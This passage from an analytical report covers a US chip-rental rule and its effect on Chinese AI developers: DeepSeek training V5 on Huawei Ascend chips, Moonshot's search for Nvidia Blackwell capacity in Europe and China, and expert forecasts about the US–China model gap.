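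#### DeepSeek's attempt to train V5 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek is the most important test of whether Huawei's chips can train a leading model. Its plan to train on them predates the rule. According to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), The Information reported in October that DeepSeek was helping Huawei design chips and wanted to start training on Huawei's 950DT by the end of 2026. Huawei engineers working in DeepSeek's offices were taking its suggestions on how the chips should calculate and exchange data.

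Reports differ on whether DeepSeek has started training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a 3 November report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek "plans" to do so, having used the chips mainly for inference. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, also puts full training in the following year. But about two weeks after the STAR Market Daily report, the Wall Street Journal's sources said DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on the chips. They may have meant early tests, with the main run still to come. DeepSeek was also moving computing power from its chatbot to training in mid-November, but it isn't known whether those were Huawei or Nvidia chips.

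DeepSeek has already shown that Ascend chips work well for inference. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software that runs its V4.1-Flash model for large numbers of users on the Ascend 950. The company says each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. TecnoAndroid calculates that this is nearly 40% of what DeepSeek earns from a Blackwell chip.

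Training is harder for these chips than generating answers because it depends more on arithmetic speed. Generating answers depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the 950DT's memory is half as fast as the GB200's. The 950DT is further behind in arithmetic. TecnoAndroid puts its 8-bit speed at 17% of the GB200's, though Nvidia's published speed for the GB200 suggests about 21%.

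With software written for it, however, the 950DT may do better in training than its specifications suggest. Reading a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, as training does, and in DeepSeek's system the 950DT did this at a third of a Blackwell chip's speed. But Exame points out that DeepSeek measured the speed of its software for exchanging data between Ascend chips on experimental hardware that engineers had adjusted by hand. Exame also notes that tests of single components don't show how a whole training run would perform.

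The largest completed training job in the reports is still the post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on older Ascend chips, which adjusted all of the model's 1.6 trillion weights, according to James. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) nevertheless described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. Pre-training a model of V4-Pro's size would take far more chips and much longer.

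Even if V5 disappoints, Huawei's progress in inference could indirectly help with training. A company that serves its users with Ascend chips can use its Nvidia chips in China to train models. This would help DeepSeek and others with Nvidia chips in China more than Moonshot, which rents most of its chips abroad.

#### The search for chips in Europe and China

Moonshot began looking for chips in Europe before the rule. In early November, CNBC reported that the company wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips there (Dobler, 2026, *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*). About that many chips would train the hypothetical K4 in three months. But Moonshot mainly wanted them for inference, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. At that time, European neoclouds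 could rent to Chinese companies without restriction (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

Reuters' second source said Moonshot had since stepped up this search. Moonshot will now face the same licence requirement as in Malaysia, because the rental control covers data centres everywhere outside the United States. A cluster of 8,000 Blackwell chips is 24 times the threshold. Small rentals would remain legal but would suit inference better than training.

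Industry insiders told the Journal that some Chinese companies are exploring rentals in Europe and the United States through local companies with no obvious links to China. The insiders called this risky and said that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find. In Europe, the arrangement would also break the rule if the landlord knowingly provided more than the threshold without a licence, whatever name was on the contract.

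Moonshot may also have Nvidia chips in China. Documents seen by Bloomberg show it renting 32 servers there with banned B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds eight chips, the rental would give it 256, roughly a tenth of what K3 needed. Even if the documents are genuine, that would do little to make up for losing its chips abroad. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, but it would be behind DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba in adapting its software.

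### A wider gap now, less dependence later?

Chan expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. His reason is that flagship models need large pre-training runs, and Chinese developers will have fewer good chips for them. He thinks the Chinese industry could become less vulnerable to American restrictions over time, and that developers who have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start.

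People closer to the industry hold similar views. Zhang Yi, who founded the Chinese research firm iiMedia, expects "relatively acute pressure" on model training in the short term, but told AFP that the rule could speed up the use of Chinese chips. He thinks companies won't switch back once domestic hardware and software work well together. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the rule and the safeguards against distillation together as a "total lockdown" in the short term. He said developers were worried but not yet depressed, and that the restrictions had made everyone more determined to replace American chips.

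Any widening will probably take months to appear. Developers can use existing rentals until mid-February, and a model that finishes pre-training by then could come out in the spring. Test scores from early 2027 will therefore be weak evidence of the rule's effect, even if BIS refuses every licence. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Huawei's systems are reliable enough for long training runs. Until they are, he says, the size of Chinese models will also depend on how much computing power developers can get from the Nvidia chips they already have.

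Chinese developers could stop using Nvidia chips altogether and still fall further behind, because Huawei makes slower chips and can't make enough of them. Huawei plans two new chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029, but by the companies' own specifications they will still trail Nvidia's best. The Journal puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the most advanced chips. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks the restrictions could push Chinese companies to take chip development more seriously, but says "it is going to take a while".

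Americans disagree about whether the rule changes China's plans. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that it is better to keep China reliant on American technology than to push it to develop its own. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on relations with China, replies that Chinese leaders have already decided not to depend on American technology. Beijing has been reluctant to let in H200 chips that Washington had approved, which supports Kuiken's view of Chinese policy. But Chinese companies were less committed to avoiding it, since Moonshot was still signing contracts for Nvidia chips until the rule stopped it.

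Huawei's pace will also depend on its access to chipmaking equipment. American export controls already restrict that access, and US lawmakers are considering tighter limits.
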